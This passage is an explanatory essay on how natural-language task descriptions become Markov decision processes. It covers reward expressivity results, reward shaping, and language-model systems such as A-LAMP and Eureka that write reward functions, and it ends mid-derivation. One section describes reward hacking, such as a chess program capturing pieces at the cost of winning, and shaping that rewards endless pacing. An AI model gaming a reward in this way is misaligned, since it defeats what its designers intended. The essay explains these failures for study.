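# The gap between a task described in words and its encoding as a reinforcement learning problem

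## The task description and the decision process it becomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it to control robots, manage networks and train language models. The agent learns from a Markov decision process (MDP) rather than from a description of the task in words. An MDP is a formal decision problem made of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a discount factor and a starting state. Someone has to write the MDP, usually from only a few sentences of ordinary language.

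An encoding is the whole formal problem that someone writes for a task, including the simulator code, reward and ending conditions. It is faithful if it ranks behaviours the way the person who described the task would. If the encoding defines a task with a different meaning, the difference is a semantic misalignment, which can occur even in code that runs without errors.

*A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025), a paper on a system of language models that writes encodings automatically, uses a task description that shows the difficulty. A base station serves four users, 20, 50, 50 and 80 metres away, and only one of them can transmit in each time slot. The quality of each user's channel changes over time. The transmission rate is calculated from channel quality, transmission power and noise using Shannon's formula, which gives the highest rate that a noisy channel can carry. The goal is a scheduling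 strategy that "maximizes overall network performance while adhering to system constraints". This description does not yet define a problem that a computer can solve, though most engineers would find it reasonable.

### The parts of the decision process

Sutton and Barto (2018) define the formal problem in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. At each discrete time step, the agent receives the current state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. For the base station, the state might be the current channel quality of all four users, and the action might be choosing one user to serve.

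The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action, and they cannot depend on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the designer must include in the state everything about the past that affects the future.

A reward that depends only on the current step (state, action, next state) is a Markov reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, or for choosing among actions with set probabilities. Following a policy from start to end produces a trajectory, one sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

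G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from the starting state. Policies are compared only by expected return, so if one policy is safer than another but both have the same expected return, they are equally good in the MDP.

The discount factor, γ, sets how much later outcomes matter. In an overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to hurry. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 means looking about two seconds ahead.

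This machinery rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate the question of what the task is from the question of which signal expresses it to a learner. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who must learn it from the rewards she sets. They note that if Alice thinks of the task in natural language, reward may fail to convey it, because words and rewards are at such different levels of abstraction.

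### What a description leaves open

A task description is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that the designer must make to encode the task. Almost every description of a real task is underspecified somewhere, and the wireless description is more detailed than most.

The first choice is what to include in the state. Channel quality is an obvious candidate, but the state could also include how long each user has waited and how much data is in each user's queue. Je-Gal, Yi and Lee published one encoding that their system produced, and its state holds channel gains, path loss, shadowing and distances, with no record of past service. The task description neither requires nor excludes such a record, and Sutton and Barto call choices of this kind "more art than science".

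The description also leaves the set of actions open. In it, the system operates at 10,000 milliwatts, which could be a fixed setting or a maximum. If it is a maximum, the base station should also choose its power in each slot. Sutton and Barto make a similar point about driving, where the actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go.

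The description mentions interference but gives no figure for it, and it doesn't specify how quickly channels change. The published encoding relies on something external to update the channel gain at each step. The noise figure is also ambiguous, because the description gives a noise density of −106 dBm, but dBm is a unit of power, and a density should be a power per hertz. If the figure is per hertz, Shannon's formula gives about 4 megabits per second at the bottom of the permitted range of channel gains and about 81 at the top, so the best channel is nineteen times as fast as the worst. If it is the noise across the whole 5 MHz band, the rates are about 110 and 193, and the best channel is less than twice as fast. The amount of total data rate lost by treating users fairly therefore depends on the reading. The published formula uses the per-hertz one.

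The description also omits the termination condition, the rule that decides when an episode ends. The published encoding sums discounted rewards over infinitely many slots but gives no value for the discount factor. Such choices are sometimes harmless. Sutton and Barto encode balancing a pole on a cart either as separate episodes, with a reward of 1 for every step before the pole falls, or as one endless task, with discounting and a reward of −1 at each fall. Both encodings favour keeping the pole up as long as possible.

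In other tasks, the ending and the reward interact badly. One of the textbook's exercises concerns a robot in a maze that receives 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. Every route that eventually leads out earns exactly 1, so the robot has no reason to hurry. A reward of −1 per step fixes this because shorter routes then earn more. However, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. If the constant is 2, each step inside the maze earns 1, and the best policy is never to leave.

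Goals also conflict, and a reward function has to assign a number to each of them. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot that collects empty cans receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. Whoever wrote the encoding has decided that a rescue is as bad as the loss of three cans. A person who asks for a tidy office and a charged robot has given no such number. Abel and colleagues quote earlier researchers on how hard it is to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall.

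When a description leaves out part of the task, the natural remedy is to ask the person who wrote it. Language models are not yet good at this, at least for tasks in general. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested models that could question a user who had left out part of the task. On average, the models recovered the intended task only 22 to 32 per cent of the time.

### Three readings of "overall network performance"

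Suppose the four users' channels never change, and each slot delivers 10, 4, 4 or 1 units of data depending on which user is served. The numbers are invented, but their order matches the distances in the description, which has one near user, two in the middle and one far away.

If performance means the total rate, the best policy is to serve the first user in every slot. The network then carries 10 units per slot, but the other three users get nothing. *Smart Scheduling based on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cellular Networks* (2021) describes a real scheduler of this type, maximum carrier-to-interference, which gives resources to the users with the best channels.

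Performance might instead mean proportional fairness. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an allocation as proportionally fair if, for every other feasible allocation, the users' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the users' average rates. Each of these logarithms is the logarithm of the user's share of the slots plus the logarithm of their rate when served. The second term is fixed, so the sum is greatest when the shares are equal. Each user then gets a quarter of the slots, and the total is 4.75. Switching from this allocation to the first policy would raise the first user's rate by 300 per cent and cut each of the others by 100 per cent, so the percentage changes add up to zero.

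Under a third reading, the network's performance is the average rate of its worst-off user. The best policy then equalises the average rates by giving each user slots in inverse proportion to their speed. Since 1/10 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.6, each user averages 1/1.6 = 0.625 units. The total falls to 2.5, and the slowest user occupies five of every eight slots.

| Reading | Slots per user, out of 32 | Average rate per user | Total rate |
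|---|---|---|---|
| Total rate | 32, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Proportional fairness | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2.5, 1, 1, 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Worst-off user | 2, 5, 5, 20 | 0.625 each | 2.5 |

The word "overall" suggests the total, but engineering practice tends to favor fairness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling in Cellular Networks* (2019) lists proportional fairness among the most widely used methods, and according to *Spatial Deep Learning for Wireless Scheduling* (2018), practical scheduling almost always requires fairness. Je-Gal, Yi and Lee meant the total. Their reward is the rate of whichever user the base station serves, so a greedy scheduler, which always picks the currently fastest channel, is optimal. They set the task and can say what they meant by it, but another engineer could not have worked that out from the sentence.

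A fairness goal also changes what the rest of the encoding needs. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, point out that fairness over long-run averages is not a sum of separate rewards for each slot. The base station's best action therefore depends on which users it has already served. The example with fixed rates has only one state, so a policy that always takes the same action in a given state would only ever serve one user. Their solution is to let the policy choose at random and to optimise a function of the average rewards directly.

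The alternative is to enlarge the state. Suppose an episode lasts 32 slots, the state includes a running count of each user's slots, and γ is 1. The reward is zero until the last slot, when it equals either the sum of the logarithms of the average rates (with a large finite penalty for any user left with nothing) or the lowest average rate. Both versions are ordinary MDPs with Markov rewards, and their best policies produce the last two rows of the table. If an episode lasts only four slots, the best policy under either version gives each user one slot, because any other division leaves someone with nothing. Here, the episode length affects whether the two ideas of fairness differ in practice, but the description doesn't specify it.

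### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the network's owner wanted fair service, but the trained scheduler ignores distant users. One possible cause is that the best policy under the encoding is not what the owner meant. If the reward is total rate, the best policy is to ignore distant users, and further training will only make the scheduler do so more reliably.

Training may also fail to find the best policy under a sound encoding. This could plausibly happen with the 32-slot encoding, since the agent receives no reward for 31 slots and then a single number for the whole episode. Engineers often respond with reward shaping, which adds extra reward to guide learning, separate from the reward that defines the task. If the extra reward changes which policy is best, it introduces an error into the encoding.

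The remaining kind of failure is code that does not run. It is the easiest to notice, because the computer reports an error.

In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, a paper on robot tasks, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) separately measure whether the MDP is logically correct and aligned with the task, whether the code executes, and whether the trained policy passes a test of the intended behaviour. They found that some runs failed in training even with a valid MDP and a working simulator, often because of badly balanced reward weights or inconsistent coordinate frames. They class these as problems of numerical calibration, but this category overlaps with errors in the MDP itself, since a weight is part of the reward and a bad enough weight changes which policy is best.

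To tell a training failure from a wrong choice of goal, one can work out what a perfect learner would do. This is feasible in a small problem. Je-Gal, Yi and Lee did it for their wireless task, and their trained policy came close to the greedy scheduler. That is good evidence against a training failure, but the comparison could not have exposed a wrong choice of goal, because both policies are scored with the same reward.

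### How the gap differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits a reward that is already wrong. In a standard example from Sutton and Barto, a designer who wants a program to win at chess might also reward it for capturing pieces, and the program might then find ways to capture pieces even if it loses the game.

The gap between description and encoding exists as soon as someone has written the reward, before any training, and it may go unnoticed for a long time. If a chess program is rewarded for capturing pieces instead of winning, the encoding is wrong from the start. But capturing pieces usually helps to win, so a weak program may appear to be learning the right game. The error may not show until a stronger program starts giving up wins to capture more pieces.

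A gap can also exist without a hack. The scheduler that serves only the nearest user follows the most obvious policy for its reward, without exploiting a loophole. The error can also lie in other parts of the encoding. A simulator that uses the wrong unit for noise can make a poor schedule look like the best one, even if the reward is exactly what the owner wanted.

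## When a reward function captures a task, and when none can

A better reward or a corrected simulator would fix the errors described so far. But for some tasks, once the designer has chosen the states and actions, no Markov reward ranks behaviours the way the person wants. Abel and colleagues proved that such tasks exist, and later papers have shown which familiar requests are among them.

### Three ways to define a task

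To show that no reward function expresses a task, one must define the task without mentioning reward. Abel and colleagues find that defining it only by a goal to reach or a best policy to follow leaves out too much. In their example, a small grid has a goal square and a fire square. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, the definition does not distinguish a robot that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square. Both fail, but most people would strongly prefer one to the other.

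The paper offers three richer definitions of a task, each with its own test of whether a reward realises the task. The tests compare expected returns or returns from the starting state.

| Type of task | What the person specifies | When a reward realises it |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are acceptable | All acceptable policies have the same expected return, and every other policy has a lower one |
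| Partial order on policies | Which policies are better than, worse than or equal to which others | The expected returns follow the same order |
| Partial order on trajectories | Which sequences of N steps are better than, worse than or equal to which others | The discounted returns over N steps follow the same order |

The policies here are deterministic, so they always take the same action in a given state. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked, so a person can name a few excellent policies and a few terrible ones and have no opinion about the rest. An order on trajectories suits requests about how the agent reaches a goal, such as getting there safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

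### Two rooms with a window in each

The paper's central example has two states and two actions. We can picture the states as a left room and a right room, and the agent as a security robot that starts on the left. In each room, the robot either checks the window or skips it, then moves to the other room. The four deterministic policies are to check both windows, only the left, only the right, or neither.

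Suppose the owner says "don't skip both windows", which makes three of the four policies acceptable. Write Lc and Ls for the rewards for checking and skipping in the left room, and Rc and Rs for those in the right room. The expected returns are:

- check both: (Lc + γRc) / (1 − γ²)
- check only the left: (Lc + γRs) / (1 − γ²)
- check only the right: (Ls + γRc) / (1 − γ²)
- skip both: (Ls + γRs) / (1 − γ²)

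Checking both windows and checking only the left one differ only in the right room, so their returns are equal only if Rc = Rs. Likewise, checking both and checking only the right one have equal returns only if Lc = Ls. When both equalities hold, skipping both windows earns as much as the other three policies, so any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes this unwanted policy optimal.

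Abel and colleagues also consider a looser "range" criterion, which lets acceptable policies have different expected returns as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. Under this criterion, a reward can capture the owner's request. With a reward of 1 for checking, 0 for skipping and γ = 0.9, checking both windows earns 10, checking only one earns 5.3 or 4.7, and checking neither earns 0. But this reward makes checking both windows about twice as good as checking one, a preference the owner never expressed. A well-trained robot will always check both, which is harmless unless the owner had a reason to keep the other options open.

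Some tasks cannot be captured even under the range criterion. Suppose the owner wants the robot to check exactly one window. By the formulas above, the returns for checking both windows and skipping both add up to the same total as the returns for the two policies that check a single window. The single-window policies therefore cannot both beat both of the others, because their total would then be larger. This environment allows 15 non-empty sets of acceptable policies. A reward can make 9 of them exactly optimal and can capture 13 under the range criterion. The remaining two are "check exactly one window" and "treat both windows alike".

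Theorem 4.1 in the paper states that, for each of the three types of task, there are combinations of task and environment for which no Markov reward realises the task. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not fix this for the exactly-one-window task. A more natural example is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. If a reward makes going left everywhere and going up everywhere both optimal, it also makes any zigzag of the two optimal, which the task forbids.

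The problem is sometimes harmless. If the only acceptable policy includes an instruction for a room that the robot never enters, no reward can distinguish that policy from one that differs only in that instruction. The owner loses nothing, because the two policies produce identical behaviour.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people do not choose their tasks at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often no reward function can capture a real task.

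### Finding a reward or proving that there is none

Theorem 4.3 shows, however, that for any finite environment and any task of the three types, a procedure can either find a reward that realises the task or establish that none exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input.

The procedure works because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. In a known environment, these weights are fixed and only the rewards are unknown, so the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, can then be used to find the rewards that give the acceptable policies the largest margin over the others. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

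For a set of acceptable policies, the program only needs to compare them with their neighbours, meaning unacceptable policies whose action differs from an acceptable one's in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, but each has only eight others that differ from it in one state. This is enough because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through one of these neighbours before it reaches the acceptable set. The starting policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which is already worse than every acceptable policy.

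The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment is finite, and the designer knows its transition probabilities.
- The reward is Markov and deterministic, and can take any real value.
- The policies are deterministic.
- The discount factor is part of the environment.
- Only returns from the starting state count, and it does not matter how hard the reward is to learn from.

If the designer has to pick rewards from a finite list instead of using any real numbers, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

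The procedure also needs the task as a formal list of policies or trajectories, and such a list can be enormous. An environment with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic policies. A one-sentence description of a task doesn't provide such a list, so the procedure helps express a task only after somebody has settled what the task is. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so it matters which environment the reward is for. This causes difficulty when the person describing the task has a different environment in mind from the one being simulated.

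When the information is available, the method works in practice. It was tested on the grid with the fire, where the robot slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. The task was to learn either of two very cautious policies, which never step towards a neighbouring fire or risk slipping into it. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

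### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to reproduce the person's ranking of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, and not just to pick out the optimal ones. They do so because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies determines what the agent ends up doing. A task that consists of a single deterministic policy is easy to capture, since a reward of 0 for the action it takes and −1 for any other action makes that policy optimal. They examine three kinds of request.

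"Judge the network by its worst-off user" combines several goals, one for each user. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express a combination of goals only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum of them. The proof uses the same discounted counts of states and actions as the linear program. The expected return for each goal is a linear function of these counts, and so is the expected return for any single reward that replaces the goals. If two policies have the same expected return for every goal, they must also have the same expected return for the single reward. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the goals' expected returns.

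A network with two users shows why a single reward cannot capture the worst-off rule. Always serving the first user gives average rates of 1 and 0, always serving the second gives 0 and 1, and choosing at random in each slot gives 0.5 and 0.5. The worst-off rule ranks the random policy highest. Under any single reward, however, the random policy's expected return is the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed both. A single reward also cannot capture strict priorities between goals, or rules that maximise one goal while keeping another above a threshold. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as when the same user is always the worst off.

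Someone who says "I'd rather have a dependable route than one that is faster on average" is averse to risk. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference by applying a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, to the reward. The certain option then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no new reward can have a return that is always the square root of the original return, because any reward that orders all trajectories in the same way as the original has a return that is a rescaled and shifted copy of it.

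The proof again represents each trajectory by its discounted counts, which always add up to 1/(1 − γ). When γ is at least 0.5, a trajectory that switches between two state-action pairs can divide this total between them in any proportion. Enough trajectories therefore have tied returns to determine the linear function that produces the returns, apart from its scale and offset. Intuitively, the square root makes each additional unit worth less than the one before, but a Markov reward does not depend on how many units the agent already has.

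The theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including those that are impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines the whole history, so the designer can transform the return in any way.

The remaining kind of task, called modal, concerns what the agent could do. The paper's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". Imagine two buildings that differ only in whether the storeroom door locks behind the robot. Entering the storeroom should carry a penalty only where the door locks. A designer who knows whether it locks can work out which states allow a return and write an ordinary reward accordingly. But a single reward function gives the same number for entering the storeroom in both buildings, so it cannot be right in both.

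Skalse and Abate argue that listing the safe states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents learn in unknown environments. The objection is weaker when the designer wrote the simulator and can compute the list. A modal request, which concerns what the agent is able to do, then only adds work. The danger is that the list may be wrong if the real building's doors differ from those in the simulator.

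### Adding memory to the state

Many of these tasks become expressible if the state contains more information. Suppose the security robot's state in the right room also records whether it checked the left window. A reward of 1 for doing the opposite of what it did in the left room then expresses "check exactly one window" in an ordinary MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives everyday examples, such as a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, or for serving food only with hands that have stayed clean since the last wash. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on planning, had already presented an algorithm that turns a decision process with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent MDP. Temporal logic and reward machines can specify such histories compactly.

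A policy that accounts for risk may not need the full history if the state includes the reward accumulated so far. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that every policy based on the full history has a counterpart that uses only the original state and this running total and produces the same distribution of outcomes.

Adding history to the state makes the problem larger to learn. In the 32-slot version of the base-station task, keeping a running count of each user's slots turns one state into 52,360 states in which the base station has to choose a user. Recording the exact order of service would produce about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible histories by the last slot. The designer has to find a small summary that still contains everything the task depends on, and a description in words rarely indicates what that summary should include.

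The need for memory is sometimes hard to spot. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each goal is an ordinary MDP, and adding their values seems reasonable. Working forever is then worth 3.00 and playing forever 1.00, but playing once and working from then on is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays now and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

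The best plan requires the agent to remember that it has already played. Pitis proves that, under standard conditions on rational choice, no Markov reward can combine goals whose discount factors differ. The proposed repair enlarges the state and needs only one extra parameter per goal. Valued from the first day, playing on the second day and working afterwards adds 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, whereas working from the second day adds 2.70, so an agent that tracks how much each goal's weight has shrunk will stick to its plan and work.

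Memory does not help a reward function express the worst-off rule as Skalse and Abate state it, because their rule applies to each user's expected total. A base station with two users could toss a coin every morning and serve only the winner all day. The rule would count this as fair because both users have the same expected service, although one of them gets nothing each day. The 32-slot encoding instead rewards the lowest average rate delivered within an episode, so the coin toss scores zero. A network owner who asks for fairness probably wants it within each episode, which a reward function can express with a larger state.

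### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

These results bear on Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, that reward can capture any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. They show that a Markov reward can capture these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions, and they have also published a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

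Four of the conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a chance of an apple to the same chance of a banana, if the gambles are otherwise identical.
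- Continuity: if one option lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the option in the middle.

These four already guarantee a reward of some kind. The reward for each step is the change that step makes to the value of the history so far. In general, though, computing this reward requires remembering the complete history.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. It requires that adding the same first step to two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. The shared step can therefore weaken or erase the preference, but not reverse it. "Check exactly one window" breaks this condition because the owner wants the robot to check the right window if it skipped the left one, and to skip the right window if it checked the left one.

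Bowling and colleagues allow the discount factor to vary from step to step, so their result covers more than the MDPs with a constant γ used here. It establishes the conditions under which a reward can express a goal, but not whether people's goals meet them.

Preferences that involve a budget can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to make as many trips as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A makes 20 trips a day and uses 10 units, and plan B makes 30 trips and uses 12. The company prefers A because B is over budget. Now suppose the company will use the plan it chooses on only half of the days, picked at random, and an economical plan that uses 6 units on the rest. Average use falls to 8 units with A and 9 with B. Both are within budget, so the company now prefers B, which makes more trips. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and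 conclude that constrained goals do not always fit their definition of a goal. But people set budgets all the time, so the example seems to cast more doubt on whether independence describes real requests than on whether a budget is a goal.

Completeness is also open to question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis rules out goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. Philosophers have offered justice and mercy as an example.

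Continuity rules out absolute priorities, such as "never take any risk of injury to save time". Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, formalise this kind of priority as a "Safety First" condition, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe option. No single number for an injury can enforce this condition. With a penalty of a million, the agent will still accept a one-in-two-million risk for a gain of 1. They propose a reward with two components, where the second matters only when options tie on the first. Optimal policies for such a reward keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for an ordinary reward.

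In a finite environment where only deterministic policies matter, a large enough penalty reproduces the safety-first order, because there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between policies. To set the penalty, the designer has to know roughly how small that difference is.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest thinking of reward as a language whose syntax is the numbers and whose meaning is the ranking of policies they produce. On this view, two rewards with quite different numbers can mean the same thing. The paper compares Markov reward with about ten alternatives. Several of these, including average reward, constraints and temporal logic, can express more, but Markov reward is especially convenient for standard planning and learning methods.

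### Shaping that leaves the task unchanged

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to speed up learning, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot stands two steps from an exit, reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the exit. Walking straight out now gives a discounted return of 2.8. Stepping forward and back forever gives about 5.3, so the best policy is never to leave.

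Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to bonuses of the wrong form, and identified a form that is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which indicates roughly how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

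[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the trajectory goes on forever, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If it ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, every trajectory from the same starting state gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

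In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the exit. The first step forward then earns a bonus of 1.1 and the last step earns 1, while a step back from one step away to two earns −0.8. Walking straight out earns a total bonus of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Pacing back and forth forever also earns exactly 2, so the reward for the exit still determines which behavior is better. Abel and Ho illustrate the same point with a marathon runner who is pleased by every improvement on the previous day's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best plan is to slow down and improve repeatedly.

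Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added bonus can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to use one safely. The guarantee preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is mistaken.

If a time limit ends the episode while the final state has a non-zero potential, the leftover term depends on where the robot stopped and can change the ranking. Another problem arises when a program estimates the potential from incomplete information. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that predicts rewards from camera images. If two situations look identical on camera but differ in a way that matters to the task, the theoretical guarantee no longer applies. In the paper's tests, two cameras usually captured the whole scene. Where cameras cannot do so, a model that remembers earlier images can restore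 the guarantee.

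## How language models turn a description into a decision process

Reward shaping starts from a reward that already defines the task. The first systems that used language models to write reward functions also started with part of the problem defined. Engineers supplied a working simulator, and sometimes a test of success, and the model wrote only the reward. Newer systems start with only the description and write the whole MDP, so the language model also makes the choices that the description leaves open.

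### From reward code to whole encodings

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position" and a compact outline of the simulator's objects and functions, and GPT-4 returned reward code. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, policies trained with this code did about as well as policies trained with expert-tuned rewards, or better. Running the code and feeding the error messages back to GPT-4 cut the error rate from 10 per cent to nearly zero.

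This loop could not detect ambiguity. For example, the instruction for a four-legged robot to "lie down" did not specify which way up its body should be. A person had to watch a video of the trained robot and say which way was right before the system could write a better reward.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to search for reward functions. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each one and scores it with a fitness function. GPT-4 then revises the best candidate, using a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training. This cycle runs five times. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. But the fitness function, which served as the ground truth, came with each benchmark, so someone had already encoded the task. Eureka found rewards that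 were easier to learn from, which addresses training failures rather than the gap between a description and its encoding.

*Agent^2* (2025) describes an intermediate step in which a language model redesigns the observations and actions around an existing environment's code. A-LAMP (December 2025) needs only a written description of the task.

### A-LAMP's stages

A-LAMP passes a description through a fixed series of prompts, and most of the prompts include what earlier stages produced. Je-Gal, Yi and Lee published the full output of one trial on a drone delivery task, which they counted as a success. The drone flies over a 50 × 50 grid and carries packages between random locations. It starts with 100 to 150 units of energy and uses 1 per move and 2 per delivery. According to the description, it "must plan its route efficiently" to finish before its energy runs out. The stages produced the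 following:

- Parameters: the grid size, the range of starting energy, the energy costs, the number of packages, and the pickup and delivery locations.
- Objective: complete all deliveries while minimising energy use.
- Variables: the route, the order of pickups and deliveries, and the drone's current position and energy.
- Constraints: the drone must pick up each package before delivering it, its energy must never fall below zero, and so on.
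- Formal model: an expected discounted sum of rewards, with the constraints written as equations and inequalities.
- State, action and reward: the state holds the drone's position, its energy, and whether it has picked up and delivered each package. The actions are four moves, picking up and delivering. The reward is 10 for a delivery and −1 for a move, with a further charge for the energy a delivery uses.
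- Environment and code: rules for updating the position and energy, then a Python program that trains a policy. The system runs this program and sends any errors back for repair.

The state omits the pickup and delivery locations, which change in every episode, so a policy given only this state cannot determine where to fly. The error probably began in the first stage, whose prompt defines parameters as values that are "already known". The model classified the locations as parameters, and later stages treated them as constants.

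The reward also discourages most deliveries. Two random points on this grid are 33 moves apart on average, so the movement penalty for carrying a single package usually exceeds the reward of 10 for delivering it. Trying to pick up a package where there is none carries no penalty under the published formula. Unless several packages lie close together, the best policy is therefore to stay in place. The request was to finish all the deliveries and use energy sensibly, but this reward lets the agent skip deliveries to save energy, at a rate nobody chose.

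Je-Gal, Yi and Lee report that the trained policy performed competitively against an optimal baseline. The program may therefore have differed from the written MDP, or the baseline may have had the same flaws.

Some early mistakes do no damage. For mountain-car, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the objective stage gave the goal as "minimize the cumulative reward". With a reward of −1 per step, this would mean taking as long as possible, but the reward stage still produced a description of the reward as encouraging the car to arrive quickly. For cart-pole, the constraint stage required the cart's velocity never to be negative, which would stop it moving left, but the system then used a ready-made simulator without that rule. Both are textbook tasks, and GPT-4o has presumably seen many correct versions of them, but a new task would lack that protection against early mistakes.

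### Why errors accumulate

ARPG, the successor that Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues published in 2026, keeps its predecessor's order of stages and adds one that summarises the robot's technical file. Each modelling stage gives its own output a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is low, the language model is given a separate prompt to check the output against a list of requirements and return a diagnosis. The stage then runs again, while the accepted outputs of earlier stages stay fixed. Once the MDP is complete, the language model uses further prompts to write the parts of the simulator, some of them in parallel.

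The modelling phase forms a chain from the description x, through intermediate outputs y, to the finished MDP z:

x → y₁ → y₂ → … → y_L → z

Let pᵢ be the probability that output i is wrong, given that all the earlier ones are right. The whole MDP is then right with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_L), where L is the number of outputs. If each of seven outputs has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, given that the earlier ones are right, the MDP is correct about 70 per cent of the time.

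Correction lowers the error rate but can also introduce errors. In the paper's model, α is the probability that one round of correction fixes a wrong output, and β is the probability that a correct output becomes wrong because of changes elsewhere. If the current error probability is p, the next one is at most

(1 − α)p + β(1 − p) = (1 − α − β)p + β

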